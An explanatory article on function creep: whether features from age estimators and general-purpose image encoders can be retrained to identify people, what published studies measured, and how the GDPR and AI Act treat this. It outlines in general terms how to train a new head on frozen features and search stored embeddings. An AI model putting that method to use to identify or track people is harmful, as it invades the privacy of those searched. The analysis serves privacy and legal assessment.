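# Reusing a model's features to identify people: function creep and reasonably foreseeable misuse in EU law

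## How a model built for another task can be reused to identify people

Many neural networks analyse photographs of people for purposes other than recognising them, such as estimating age, counting the faces in a crowd or finding copies of an image. Such a network first turns the photograph into a list of numbers, which can carry information about who is in the picture even if nobody intended it. Someone who has the network can train a small new component to identify people from those numbers. Two European Union laws bear on this reuse. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI systems largely by their intended use, with some attention to misuse that their makers could have foreseen. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what organisations may do with personal data that they collected for a different purpose.

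### An age check at the till

In summer 2026 the Swiss convenience chain Migrolino opened a branch in Zurich where a camera at the self-checkout can check the age of customers buying alcohol. The till briefly shows a live camera image, software analyses the customer's face, and an age estimate appears within seconds (Bilanz, *Schneller zum Bier*, 2026). Customers can ask for a member of staff instead. A company spokesperson told Bilanz that the shop does not store or share images, and that the processing is anonymous and happens in real time. Switzerland is not in the EU, but France's data protection authority, the CNIL, found similar cameras in tobacco shops neither necessary nor proportionate under the GDPR, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025).

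The network inside an age estimator has two parts. The larger one, the encoder or backbone, turns a photograph into a list of numbers. The head, a small component at the end, turns that list into an age. Training fixes the weights, a large set of internal numbers that determine what both parts compute. The numbers the encoder produces for a photograph are the photograph's features. An embedding is these features written as a single vector, so that two photographs can be compared. The face network used to study privacy attacks in *FaceLeaks* (Liew and Takahashi, 2020), for example, turned images of 160 by 160 pixels into embeddings of 512 numbers.

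Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, write this arrangement as $M = C \circ E$. The model $M$ applies the encoder $E$ to an input $x$ to get the features $z = E(x)$, then applies the head $C$ to $z$. $E$ computes the features without using $C$, so anyone who has $E$ can replace the age head with another.

It is less obvious why $z$ should contain anything about identity, since an age estimator only needs enough information to estimate age. Song and Shmatikov studied a simpler case, a network trained to classify faces as male or female. Using its features, their attack model picked the right person out of 500 about a third of the time, having already seen other photographs of the same people. They call this overlearning. Part of the explanation is that the early layers of a network respond to generic visual patterns that are useful for almost any task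 involving faces. When they compared a network trained for gender with one trained for identity, the early layers had learned very similar features, and on one of the two face datasets the later layers had too. They also conjecture that varied training data pushes a network towards general features. Their evidence is that a gender classifier trained on 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of photographs of 50 people. The networks were tiny by current standards. The conjecture may be wrong, but that would not change the finding that a gender classifier's features can be used to identify people.

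### Training a new head

The cheapest way to turn an age estimator into a face recogniser starts with leaving the encoder's weights unchanged. This avoids repeating the expensive part of training, which the maker of the age estimator has already paid for. Engineers call such an encoder frozen and its outputs frozen features.

Next, the person collects photographs labelled by identity, several for each individual, and runs them through the encoder. These individuals can be different from those the finished system will recognise, such as celebrities in a research dataset, because the aim at this stage is to learn which directions in the embedding space separate one person from another.

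The next step is to train a new head on the model's features. Researchers call this head a probe when they train it to find out what information the features hold. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026), who work at the identity-verification company Persona, use a very simple probe, a matrix $W$ that maps each embedding into a space with fewer dimensions. They train $W$ on pairs of photographs, some of the same person and some of two different people, so that the mapped embeddings of the same person point in similar directions. In *Position*, Marshalkin (2026) attaches a more elaborate head to age estimators and other networks. This head learns which parts of the image to use, and Marshalkin trains it with ArcFace, a training objective from face recognition that pushes the vectors of different people apart by an angular margin.

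To compare two photographs, the system passes the embedding of each through the head, which for George and colleagues means multiplying it by $W$. Call the result $a$ for the new photograph and $b$ for the reference photograph. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{score} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}$$

Here $a \cdot b$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and $\|a\|$ is the length of $a$.

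The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. If the score reaches a threshold $\tau$, the system reports a match.

Choosing $\tau$ is the last step and is easy to do badly. George and colleagues divide the people in their datasets into three groups with nobody in common. They train $W$ on one group, set $\tau$ on another, and measure performance on the third. Without that separation, a head could score well simply because it had been trained on the faces in the test, whereas a recogniser in a shop would mostly process faces that were not in its training data.

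The holder of the weights can also skip the new head and compare the raw embeddings, which was Marshalkin's main test. Another option is to adjust the encoder itself, as Song and Shmatikov did with a dataset between 2% and 10% of the size of the original one. They also point out that the new head can attach to any layer of the encoder, so an inner layer may work if the last one has lost too much information.

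This takes little data when the encoder is good. Liew and Takahashi trained a network to recognise 20 new people from ten photographs of each, keeping all the weights fixed up to the second-last layer, and reached 99% accuracy on held-out photographs. However, their encoder was already a face recogniser, trained on labelled faces of 8,631 people. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the procedure would work on an encoder trained only on age.

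### Error rates and the size of the gallery

A recogniser can do two jobs. In verification, it tests whether two samples come from the same person, as when a phone checks its owner's face. In identification, it searches a database, called a gallery, to determine who someone is.

Two error rates measure how well the system compares faces. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Some papers call the FMR the false accept rate and report the true accept rate, which is one minus the FNMR. Raising $\tau$ lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. Either rate means little alone, since a system that rejects every pair has an FMR of zero but is useless. Researchers therefore usually report the FNMR at a fixed FMR.

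An FMR of 1% sounds respectable. In a search it multiplies, because the system compares the new face with every entry in the gallery, and the expected number of false matches is the size of the gallery times the FMR:

| People in the gallery | FMR of 1% | FMR of 0.01% | FMR of 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.00003 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |

With 10,000 people in the gallery and a false match rate (FMR) of 1%, each search returns about 100 wrong people. At 0.01%, it returns about one. Even at that rate, if errors are independent, roughly 63% of searches for somebody who is not in the gallery will return at least one wrong name. This is why, as George and colleagues report, operators aim for false accept rates between one in 10,000 and one in a million.

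It doesn't follow that a recogniser with an FMR of 1% is harmless. It cuts 10,000 candidates to about 100, which a person can look through by eye in a few minutes. An employer who wants to know which of 30 staff members appears in an anonymous photograph would get 0.3 wrong names on average. But if a shop used the same recogniser to check each of 1,000 daily customers against a list of 30 banned people, it would get about 300 false alarms a day. How much damage a weak recogniser can do therefore depends heavily on how much the user already knows. (All of these sums leave out the FNMR, which decides how often the search misses the right person altogether.)

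### What the adversary holds, and who that might be

The recipe above assumes that the adversary, as security researchers call whoever attempts the reuse, has the weights. Often the adversary has less.

Someone with the model's weights can attach a head to any layer, adjust the encoder and run the result on any photograph, all on a private machine and without leaving a trace that the vendor could find. An interface that accepts photographs and returns embeddings allows somewhat less. An adversary can still send in labelled photographs, collect the embeddings and train a head on them, and one of the two attacks that Song and Shmatikov describe needs only this access and an embedding to target. But the adversary cannot reach the inner layers, and the operator can log, limit or block requests.

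Someone who has only the stored embeddings can compare them with one another, and could work out that the same customer came in on Tuesday and again on Friday. To name that customer, they would also need either outside information, such as a record of a loyalty card used at the same till, or access to the encoder. With the encoder, they could compute an embedding from a photograph of a known person and look for the closest stored embeddings.

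In *On the Importance of Encrypting Deep Features*, Ni, Huttunen and Rahtu (2021) studied an adversary who has intercepted embeddings and can query the interface that produced them, but has neither the weights nor the original training data. Using a separate set of photographs, they trained one network to predict people's attributes from the embeddings and another to reconstruct the images, and the reconstructed pedestrians were recognisable. But their encoders were built to find the same pedestrian across several cameras, so the embeddings were designed to contain identifying information. George and colleagues tried to reconstruct faces from the embeddings of general-purpose image encoders and found that these resisted the attack. They add that this result depends on the attacker's tools and budget, and that a failed reconstruction does not prove privacy.

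Someone who sees only the model's final answer is least able to identify people. Far too many people are about 34 for an estimated age of 34 to single anyone out. More detailed outputs reveal more information. Liew and Takahashi also examined interfaces that return a similarity score for two faces, or a list of probabilities over known people, and could extract some private information from these too.

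Which of these an adversary holds depends mostly on how the vendor delivers the product. A retailer that buys an age check may receive a device with the weights on it, or may send images to the vendor's server and receive only ages. An employee of the vendor may be able to reach the weights, the logs and the training photographs. A thief gets whatever was on the stolen machine. When a developer publishes the weights openly, anyone can download and keep a copy, and the developer has no practical way to take it back. Some developers already do this, and Marshalkin chose the 14 networks in the study partly because pretrained weights were available.

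### Why deleting the images does not end the matter

The score formula takes only two embeddings and a head, so an operator that deletes the photographs but keeps the embeddings can still compute the score if it has a head.

A shop might store one embedding per visitor and erase every image the same evening. If somebody obtains the file and a working copy of the encoder a year later, they can train a new head on a public dataset and apply it to all the old embeddings. They can then run a photograph of the person they are looking for through the same encoder and rank the stored embeddings by score. The head can be trained after the visits because it works on embeddings, which the shop has kept. An embedding stored for later comparison of this kind is called a template. The search requires the encoder that produced the stored embeddings, since two separately trained networks generally place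 the same face at unrelated positions in their embedding spaces.

An assurance that a shop stores no images, like the one from Migrolino's spokesperson, therefore does not by itself rule out a later search. Bilanz reports nothing to suggest that the shop keeps embeddings, and a system that works in real time does not need to. Marshalkin emphasizes that in an ordinary age estimator the features exist only for milliseconds, while Clearview AI, a company that European regulators have fined for its face search engine, keeps embeddings in a searchable database built from billions of images. That contrast is accurate only as long as the age estimator's operator discards the features, which a customer at the till cannot check.

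Deleting all the photographs a model was trained on does not prevent new uses of the model either, as Song and Shmatikov note.

### Function creep

Function creep is the usual name for the spread of a system from the use that justified it to other uses. Critics of surveillance have used the phrase for years, mostly without defining it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". In an extract from the introduction that The Living Library reposted, Koops observes that "creep" suggests slowness, invisibility and stealth, and that the literature had never made clear exactly what is wrong with a system acquiring new uses.

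Under the definition, the change must make the system do a different kind of thing, and it must be hard to notice while it happens. Koops argues that people who call something function creep expose a break in what looks like smooth growth and call for a debate that nobody has yet held. The definition would fit a retailer that began by estimating ages, then kept embeddings to count repeat visits, then matched them against a list of banned customers, because the system would come to identify people while the camera and the till looked the same. It fits less well when a thief steals the model's weights and trains a new head on them, because the shop's own system still estimates ages and the thief has built a second one. People call both situations function creep, although the law may have to deal with them quite differently.

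Marshalkin, who works for Sumsub, a company that makes an age estimator, argues that age estimators do not process biometric data. One objection Marshalkin considers is function creep: "an adversary with model weights could train a new head on frozen features" and so identify people. Marshalkin replies that the AI Act already addresses this danger through its concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and that data protection law does so through purpose limitation and security requirements. Marshalkin also argues that the same risk exists with any neural network, including general-purpose vision models that nobody regards as biometric, and that the objection would make every photograph biometric data. An ordinary photograph also contains everything needed to identify the person in it, yet the GDPR does not treat every photograph as biometric data.

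### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Whether these replies succeed depends on what the objection is taken to say, and at least three different claims travel under its name.

One claim is that the weights contain data about the people in the training set. The evidence comes from membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a model was trained on a particular person's photographs. Liew and Takahashi attacked a face network through the smaller models built on top of it. They learned nothing from querying individual training photographs, but when they combined information at an aggregate level, they could rank a member of the training set above an outsider up to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The leak is real but modest, and it concerns people whose pictures the developer collected, perhaps years ago, not a customer in Zurich whose pictures were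 never in the training set.

Another claim is that the features computed for the face of a new person, such as the customer at the till, are themselves biometric data. That depends on whether the features allow anyone to identify that customer, in the GDPR's sense of those words. The comparison with photographs applies to this claim. If containing identity information were enough to make something biometric data, every holiday photograph would qualify, so Marshalkin is right that the claim needs more support than that.

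The remaining claim is that the weights are a tool that somebody can adapt to identify strangers, which requires no stored data about those strangers. Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, and the features still separated four races almost as well as those of a classifier trained on a mixture. This suggests that an encoder can support distinctions that were absent from its training data. The comparison with photographs does not rebut this claim, because a photograph of one customer does not help anyone recognise the next, whereas an encoder can process any face. Marshalkin nearly concedes the point by describing the retrained age estimator as "a new face recognition system".

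Whether a model contains personal data is a separate question from whether it can be reused to identify people. A network trained entirely on computer-generated faces would contain no data about any real person, but it might still adapt well to recognising real people. SSR-Net, a compact age estimator in Marshalkin's study, missed about four in five true matches on the easiest benchmark, even with a new head. It is therefore a very poor tool for identifying people, even if its weights contain data about the people it learned from.

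An age estimator's weights add next to nothing for an adversary who has fresh photographs, because much stronger face recognition networks are available to download, including the one Marshalkin used as a baseline. This is not true when the photographs are gone and only the age estimator's embeddings remain. A face recogniser needs images, so training a new head on the old features may be the only way to search them.

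## How well the reused features identify people

How useful such a search would be depends on how well the features separate one person from another. Song and Shmatikov's attack on a gender classifier identified the right person about a third of the time, while always guessing the person with the most photographs would have worked 1.4% of the time. But the attack never had to reject a stranger, which is most of what a recogniser in a shop would do.

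Later studies use that harder test. The two most relevant come from companies that sell identity verification and stand to gain if encoders like these count as non-biometric. Marshalkin discloses that Sumsub makes two of the networks in the study, including the best-performing age estimator. George and colleagues, of Persona, describe demand for image search among organisations that cannot use biometric technology. A group at Michigan State University has run similar tests, so readers can check some of the companies' figures against independent results.

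### Fourteen networks, with and without a new head

Marshalkin's 14 networks include age estimators, networks that predict sex or emotion, general-purpose image encoders and, for comparison, a dedicated face recogniser trained with the ArcFace objective (usually called ArcFace). Marshalkin tested each network on three public benchmarks. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) has 6,000 pairs of photographs, many from the news, and half the pairs show two different people. AgeDB-30 pairs photographs taken about 30 years apart. CFP-FP pairs a frontal view with a profile.

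The first test involved no training. Marshalkin took the features from various layers of each network, averaged them over the image, compared them by cosine score and reported the best layer. At a false match rate (FMR) of 1%, Sumsub's age estimator missed 27% of the true matches on LFW, while ArcFace missed 0.23%. The other age estimators missed between 57% and 95%.

For the second test, Marshalkin froze each network and trained a new head on its last layer, using Glint360k, a research dataset of roughly 360,000 people that had also served to train the ArcFace baseline. The last layer of an image network typically produces a separate vector $z_i$ for each of $n$ regions of the image. Plain averaging gives every region the same say, whereas the new head learns which regions to favour:

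$$\text{plain: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i \qquad\qquad \text{new head: } \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i V z_i$$

The head learns the matrix $V$. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one and depend on how well each region matches a pattern that the head also learns, so the area around the eyes can count for more than the background. A further step maps the result to an embedding. The table gives the false non-match rate (FNMR) at an FMR of 1%, before and after this training, for nine of the networks.

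| Network | LFW | AgeDB-30 | CFP-FP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (no new head) | 0.23% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| Sumsub's age estimator | 27% → 2% | 97% → 67% | 80% → 28% |
| Perception Encoder (general-purpose) | 21% → 3% | 98% → 73% | 80% → 33% |
| DINOv3 (general-purpose) | 37% → 3% | 96% → 68% | 81% → 36% |
| ImageNet classifier (objects and animals) | 76% → 9% | 98% → 88% | 96% → 56% |
| Age and gender network (open weights) | 67% → 10% | 98% → 92% | 89% → 54% |
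| FairFace (age, gender and race) | 57% → 20% | 98% → 97% | 82% → 74% |
| DeepFace (emotion) | 88% → 88% | 96% → 98% | 98% → 98% |
| SSR-Net (age) | 95% → 81% | 98% → 98% | 97% → 96% |

After training, Sumsub's age estimator did slightly better than the two strongest general-purpose encoders. Perhaps more surprisingly, the ImageNet classifier's misses on LFW fell from 76% to 9%, although it had learned to sort pictures of objects and animals. Much of that improvement must come from the head and the 360,000 labelled people it was trained on. But the same head and data did nothing for the emotion network and little for SSR-Net, so a head cannot make up for features that have lost the information needed to identify people.

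At the stricter false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%, the retrained Sumsub network missed 17% of true matches on LFW, 91% on AgeDB-30 and 68% on CFP-FP. Before retraining, it had missed 64% on LFW at the same FMR.

### An audit of four general-purpose encoders

George and colleagues presented their audit at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. They tested four encoders that companies use to search images: CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions; DINOv2 and DINOv3, trained on unlabelled pictures; and SSCD, which finds copies of an image. For each of two datasets, they trained a head on up to 16 photographs of each of 320 people (about 5,100 photographs in all), set the threshold on 80 other people and tested on a further 80.

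On CelebA-20, a set of celebrity photographs, and at a target false match rate of 0.01%, the heads accepted 6% of true matches with DINOv2, 7% with DINOv3, 10% with SSCD and 20% with CLIP. ArcFace accepted 94%. On VGGFace2-20, the rate was 14% with CLIP, between 2% and 6% with the other three encoders, and 80% with ArcFace. George and colleagues conclude that identity is only minimally accessible in the four encoders, and they propose a projection that removes much of the identity information that remains.

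These percentages are imprecise. The CelebA-20 test has only about 6,400 pairs of different people, so a single false match gives an FMR of 0.016%, and the test cannot measure a rate of 0.01%. VGGFace2-20 has about 16,000 such pairs, so one or two false matches would be expected at that rate. CLIP's result on CelebA-20 also varies widely. It is 19.8% in the main results, 7.3% in a sensitivity analysis with the same dataset and number of photographs per person, and 26.9% when a small non-linear network replaces the linear head. All of these results are far below ArcFace's, which is probably all the audit can establish.

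These results are also far above chance. A head with no information about identity would accept true matches at the same rate as false ones, about one in 10,000. Accepting even 6% of true matches is several hundred times that rate.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

DINOv3 accepted about 97% of true matches with the head used in Marshalkin's study, but about 7% with the head used in the study by George and colleagues.

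The two tests differ in several ways. Marshalkin's figure is for an FMR of 1%, a hundred times more lenient than the audit's target. LFW and CelebA-20 contain different photographs. Marshalkin's head could select among regions of the image, while the audit's head received one finished vector per photograph. Above all, Marshalkin's head was trained on more than a thousand times as many people. Nobody has varied these factors one by one, so how much of the gap each explains is unknown. George and colleagues increased the number of photographs per person from one to 16, which raised CLIP's result on CelebA-20 only from 16% to 20%, but they kept the number of people at 320.

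That number seems low for a serious attacker. CelebA-20 contains 6,348 people, and much larger labelled collections are in circulation. The audit describes what somebody could do with a modest set of labelled photographs, such as an employee who wants to see what the company's image search can do. Marshalkin's second test is closer to what a competent developer could do with a research dataset. However, the audit kept its training and test identities strictly apart, whereas LFW consists of public figures, some of whom may also be in Glint360k. Any overlap would inflate the scores of Marshalkin's retrained networks.

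*Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025), from Michigan State, compared raw embeddings from 41 general-purpose models, without training on labelled faces or adding a new head. At a false match rate of 1% on the LFW face dataset, a small version of CLIP accepted 84% of true matches, the best model (a large open version of CLIP) accepted 97%, and a version of DINOv2 accepted only 29%. The small CLIP's rate fell to 8% on photographs taken 30 years apart.

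*Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same laboratory, measured the stricter rate properly by comparing every possible pair in LFW, including 87 million pairs of different people. At an FMR of 0.01%, four of the stronger general-purpose encoders accepted between 63% and 79% of true matches on tightly cropped faces. On a larger web collection, they accepted between 31% and 50%, while ArcFace accepted about 99%. A large general-purpose encoder with no extra training can therefore perform far better than the audit's trained heads, although the two studies used different photographs and models.

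Some of this performance comes from cues other than the face. When Sony and colleagues widened the crop to include hair, ears and shoulders, one encoder's acceptance rate rose from 65% to 82%. George and colleagues found that background could outweigh the face in the encoders they audited. An encoder that relies partly on haircuts and surroundings might link two pictures from the same afternoon quite well but do worse with pictures taken months apart.

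### Rebuilding a face, or naming it

George and colleagues used four published methods to test whether an intruder could reconstruct a person's face from a stored embedding. They counted an attempt as successful if a separate face recogniser accepted the reconstructed face as the original person. The methods succeeded between 67% and 100% of the time on ArcFace embeddings. On embeddings from the four general-purpose encoders they succeeded at most 9% of the time, and some of those successes may be due to chance, because the recogniser's threshold was lenient. One of the four methods also reused a decoder built for ArcFace embeddings, so its poor results on the other encoders are weak evidence that those encoders' embeddings resist reconstruction.

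In an independent experiment with a similar result, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026, *Unmasking Face Embeddings*) fed CLIP embeddings of 1,500 celebrity photographs into two image generators that accept such embeddings. The resulting pictures matched the originals on 83% to 87% of seven simple traits, such as glasses, beard and age band, compared with about 60% for pictures generated from scrambled embeddings. But the rebuilt faces preserved little of the person's identity. Their average similarity to the originals, as measured by a face recogniser, was only 0.10 to 0.17, compared with about 0.5 for two real photographs of one person and 0.08 for two strangers.

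Rubab and colleagues attribute this to the generators, since the embeddings clearly held more information. Like other caption-trained models, CLIP can embed words as well as pictures, so the researchers compared each face with a list of 500 celebrity names. CLIP ranked the right name first 89% of the time, without any reference photographs. It did much better here than in the audit, where it barely recognised anyone, because its training data included these people with their names. On LFW, the same method named 87% of the faces of people with more than 50 pictures in the dataset but only 16% of those with one, so it poses little risk to private people.

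People can also be identified from disguised face templates without recovering the original images. *FaceLinkGen* (Guo and Du, 2026) matched people this way with over 98.5% accuracy, although the templates came from systems meant to preserve identity.

### Voices, eyes and writing

Speech features carry identity in much the same way. *Reducing Speaker Residual by Considering Pinhole Effect in Voice Anonymization* (2026) tests how well probes can identify the speaker from a single stream of features. A spectrogram, which records the energy at each frequency over time, gave 94% accuracy, and the pitch curve alone gave 79%. A learned summary of rhythm and intonation gave 37%, which fine-tuning against this leakage cut to 9%. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (2026) reports that depression detectors scored almost perfectly when the same speakers appeared in training and testing, apparently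 because they had accidentally learned to recognise the speakers. On new speakers, a simple detector built on frozen features from Wav2Vec 2.0, a general speech encoder, scored 54%. Encoders for everyday sounds are the closest parallel to an age estimator, because they process more than speech. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) applies speaker probes to four of them, but uses only five speakers and 100 short clips, too few to show whether such probes could pick one voice out of thousands.

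People seem easy to identify from their irises. In the 41-model benchmark, Sony and colleagues report that untrained embeddings accepted 97.6% of true matches on one set of infrared iris images, at a false match rate of 1%. Writing can also identify people, to a limited extent. Song and Shmatikov used features from a network trained to guess people's ages from their tweets to identify the author among 151 people. They were right 38% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing.

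### Whether age estimators "cannot identify individuals"

That is Marshalkin's central claim, and the paper's conclusion adds that all the age estimators perform at or near chance. The added claim is wrong for at least one of them. At an FMR of 1%, a network with no information about identity would miss 99% of true matches. SSR-Net missed 95%, which is close to chance, but Sumsub's age estimator missed only 27% before anyone had trained a head for it.

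The 2% and 17% figures are harder to reconcile with the claim. Marshalkin replies that the retrained network is a new system. That is a fair defence of the product at the till, but it does not answer the function creep objection, which is about the new system.

Marshalkin also points to the harder benchmarks, where the retrained network still did badly. How reassuring those results are depends on the setting. A person at a self-checkout stands close to the camera and roughly faces it, and a search for last month's visitors doesn't involve comparing photos taken 30 years apart. LFW is probably the better guide there. The 28% miss rate on CFP-FP would be more relevant to a street scene where many heads are half-turned.

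The true figure could be well above or below 17%, because LFW's standard test has only 3,000 pairs of different people. At an FMR of 0.01%, one expects 0.3 false matches, so the threshold depends on one or two unusually similar strangers. Marshalkin calls the measurement less stable for this reason. Even so, the true figure would have to be much lower than 17% for "cannot identify" to be a good description.

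Marshalkin limits the claim to the kinds of network in the study. An age estimator built on top of a frozen face recogniser would keep the identity information by construction, but according to Marshalkin, no deployed age estimator works like that. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because commercial vendors tend to keep their designs secret. Sumsub's own network appears in the paper only as "proprietary".

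The claim "cannot identify individuals" is therefore about right for SSR-Net and several of the other small networks. It is also true of the best age estimator in the study as a product, but that model's features can be used to identify people.

### The wrong bar for a stalker

Marshalkin judges the networks against three published standards. NIST, the US standards agency, requires an FMR of at most 0.01% and recommends an FNMR below 5% in its rules for proving identity to federal services. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login devices, sets the same two numbers. The EU's Entry/Exit System, which checks travellers at the external border, requires an FNMR below 1% at an FMR of 0.05%. Sumsub's retrained network has an FNMR of 17% on LFW, about three times the 5% limit.

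Missing that mark does not mean that a network cannot identify people, because ArcFace misses it too and nobody doubts that ArcFace is a face recogniser. In Marshalkin's results, ArcFace has an FNMR of 5.3% on AgeDB-30 and 5.5% on CFP-FP at an FMR of 0.01%. In the audit by George and colleagues, it missed 6% of true matches on one dataset and 20% on the other. The standards are meant for cooperative people and decent photographs, and they specify how good a system must be before a government or a bank relies on it to let somebody in, where an error admits an impostor or strands a traveller.

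A stalker or a private investigator faces neither of those problems, because they can discard wrong candidates by eye and try again with another photograph. The length of the candidate list and the probability that it contains the right person matter more to them. The table gives both numbers for a gallery of 10,000 people with one photograph each, calculated from Marshalkin's error rates.

| Recogniser | Wrong names on the list | Chance that the right person is on it |
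|---|---|---|
| Sumsub's age estimator, plain features | 100 | 73% |
| With the new head | 100 | 98% |
| With the new head, stricter threshold | 1 | 83% |
| With the new head, profile photograph | 100 | 72% |
| With the new head, 30-year-old photograph | 100 | 33% |
| ArcFace, stricter threshold | 1 | 99.7% |

Even the plain features would keep the right person on the list nearly three times out of four. These estimates are rough, and a gallery of people of similar age and background will produce more false matches than the strangers in LFW. The list also grows with the gallery, so the official thresholds are a sensible guide to whether a network could support mass surveillance, but they are little use for judging a search through a workplace, a school or the regular customers of one shop.

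Verification scores may understate how well a network can shortlist the right person. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, found that pairs of general-purpose encoders ranked the right person first about 70% of the time, while accepting only 22% to 32% of true matches at an FMR of 1%. Unusually, they compared embeddings from one encoder with a gallery from another. The gallery may also have included the search photograph itself, so the 70% is probably too high. A direct test on age estimators would measure how often the right person appears among the first ten or 100 results in a gallery of realistic size.

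### What the weights add

The age estimator's weights still add next to nothing for a stalker with a new photograph. Sony and colleagues list six well-known open-source face recognisers, and anyone who can train a head on Glint360k could use the same data to train a proper face recogniser.

These alternatives also weaken some of the older evidence. Song and Shmatikov showed that reusing a gender classifier identified people 7 to 15 percentage points more accurately than training a new network from scratch on the same small dataset. That was the right comparison for somebody with no better network to start from, but the advantage disappears when the alternative is a network they can download for free. Similarly, the survey *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) says that general-purpose encoders help when labelled faces are scarce but lose their advantage once there are plenty, and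 that large face datasets are not difficult to obtain. *Face, Whole-Person, and Object Classification in a Unified Space* (2025) reports that fine-tuning can make such encoders competitive even with limited data, but there is little to gain from matching a network that is already free.

However, general-purpose encoders pick up cues that face recognisers miss, so combining the two can work better than using either alone. When Sony and colleagues added one such encoder's scores to those of the face recogniser AdaFace, the share of true matches accepted on a difficult benchmark rose from 73% to 83% at a false match rate of 0.0001%. With another recogniser, ArcFace, the gain was only about one percentage point. These encoders are free to download, so the gains from combining them with face recognisers do not make an age estimator's weights any more dangerous.

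Stored embeddings remain the important exception, but the 2% figure probably does not apply to them. Marshalkin's head needs a separate vector for each region of the image, and a shop that stores one averaged vector per visitor no longer has them. The plain result of 27% is a closer estimate, and a simpler head trained on the averaged vectors might improve on it. Marshalkin reports such a head for only one network, a small age and gender estimator, where it reduced the misses on LFW from 68% to 60%.

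An intruder might not need the encoder that produced the file. Rubab and colleagues showed that a single matrix can often translate one network's embeddings into another's. They calculated the matrix from photographs that both networks had processed, and in one experiment 3,500 photographs of 350 people were enough. They did not test the method on age estimators, and it cannot restore information that the age estimator discarded. But an intruder who obtained the shop's embeddings for a few thousand known pictures could try to calculate such a matrix, then search the rest of the file with an ordinary face recogniser.

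## Whether the features or the weights count as biometric or personal data

The legal definition of biometric data is narrower than the everyday meaning, which for most people would include a searchable file of face embeddings. The definition matters because the GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify people unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Whether the definition covers the features that an encoder computes from a customer's face is a separate question from whether it covers the encoder's weights, which the vendor fixed before the customer entered the shop.

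### Two wordings in the GDPR

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that result from "specific technical processing" relating to someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. Article 9 restricts the processing of special categories of data, such as data about health, religion or ethnicity. It covers biometric data only when they are processed "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person".

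Marshalkin points out that Article 4(14) and Article 9 of the GDPR set different tests. Article 4(14) sets a capability test, which is whether the data can identify someone. Article 9 also sets a purpose test, which is whether anyone is processing the data to do so. Article 9's strict rules apply only when the data meet both tests.

| Can the data identify someone? | Is that the purpose? | Status under the GDPR |
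|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Special category data, under Article 9 |
| Yes | No | Biometric data, but under the ordinary rules |
| No | No | Ordinary personal data, if the person is identifiable |

An age estimator whose features could identify people would fall in the middle row. The shop would have to follow the ordinary rules on personal data, but it already has to because its camera films customers' faces. So as long as the system only estimates ages, whether its features are biometric data makes little practical difference under the GDPR.

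Under a purpose test, Article 9 applies when someone searches stored features for a particular person, because the purpose of the search is identification. Until then, the same file is just as easy to search but has no special protection, so protection begins only after function creep has happened.

According to Recital 51, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, photographs are biometric data only when someone processes them through "a specific technical means" that makes it possible to identify or authenticate a particular person.

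### How regulators apply the tests

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, addressed systems like age estimators in its Guidelines 3/2019 on video devices. Under paragraph 80, Article 9 does not cover processing that sorts people into categories without uniquely identifying anyone. The example in paragraph 81 is a shop that tailors its advertising to the age and gender of the customers on camera. Article 9 does not apply if the shop's system only detects those characteristics and does not generate templates "in order to uniquely identify persons".

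This exception only takes the system out of Article 9, so the shop still needs a lawful ground under Article 6 to process personal data. Marshalkin overstates the exception's effect by calling it the primary legal basis for age estimation in Europe.

The exception does not cover a shop that stores templates to recognise returning visitors and show them further advertisements. In the next paragraph of the guidelines, the EDPB regards this as unique identification, so Article 9 applies from the start, even if the shop never learns anyone's name. A retailer that moved from estimating ages to counting repeat visits with stored embeddings would probably come under Article 9 at that point, before it matched anybody against a list of banned customers.

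The EDPB later stated in Guidelines 05/2022, on facial recognition by law enforcement, that biometric data are special category data when used for either identification or authentication. Marshalkin sees a tension with the 2019 exception and reports that some national authorities now interpret it more narrowly. But authentication means verification, and an age check doesn't identify anyone or confirm who they are, so the statement alone gives little reason to narrow the exception.

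The UK kept the GDPR's definition of biometric data in its own law, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has explained the capability test in more detail. The ICO's *Biometric data guidance* (2024) splits the definition into three parts: the kind of characteristic, the technical processing and the ability to identify. According to its section *Biometric recognition*, the ability to identify concerns "the properties of the information itself", not its intended use. The ICO adds that biometric data become special category data when they are used to uniquely identify someone.

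Marshalkin quotes the ICO in support of the purpose test, and also quotes its warning that data may be biometric "if it is possible to identify someone, even if not your intention". Both statements can be right because the first is about Article 9 and the second is about Article 4(14). When the ICO examined the age estimation company Yoti, it decided only the Article 9 question.

However, the ICO's capability test is demanding. In the passages that Marshalkin quotes, the information itself must single someone out "with accuracy", and other information that the holder has or could obtain does not count. If an employer could match an embedding to one of 30 staff members only because the list is so short, the embedding would not meet this test.

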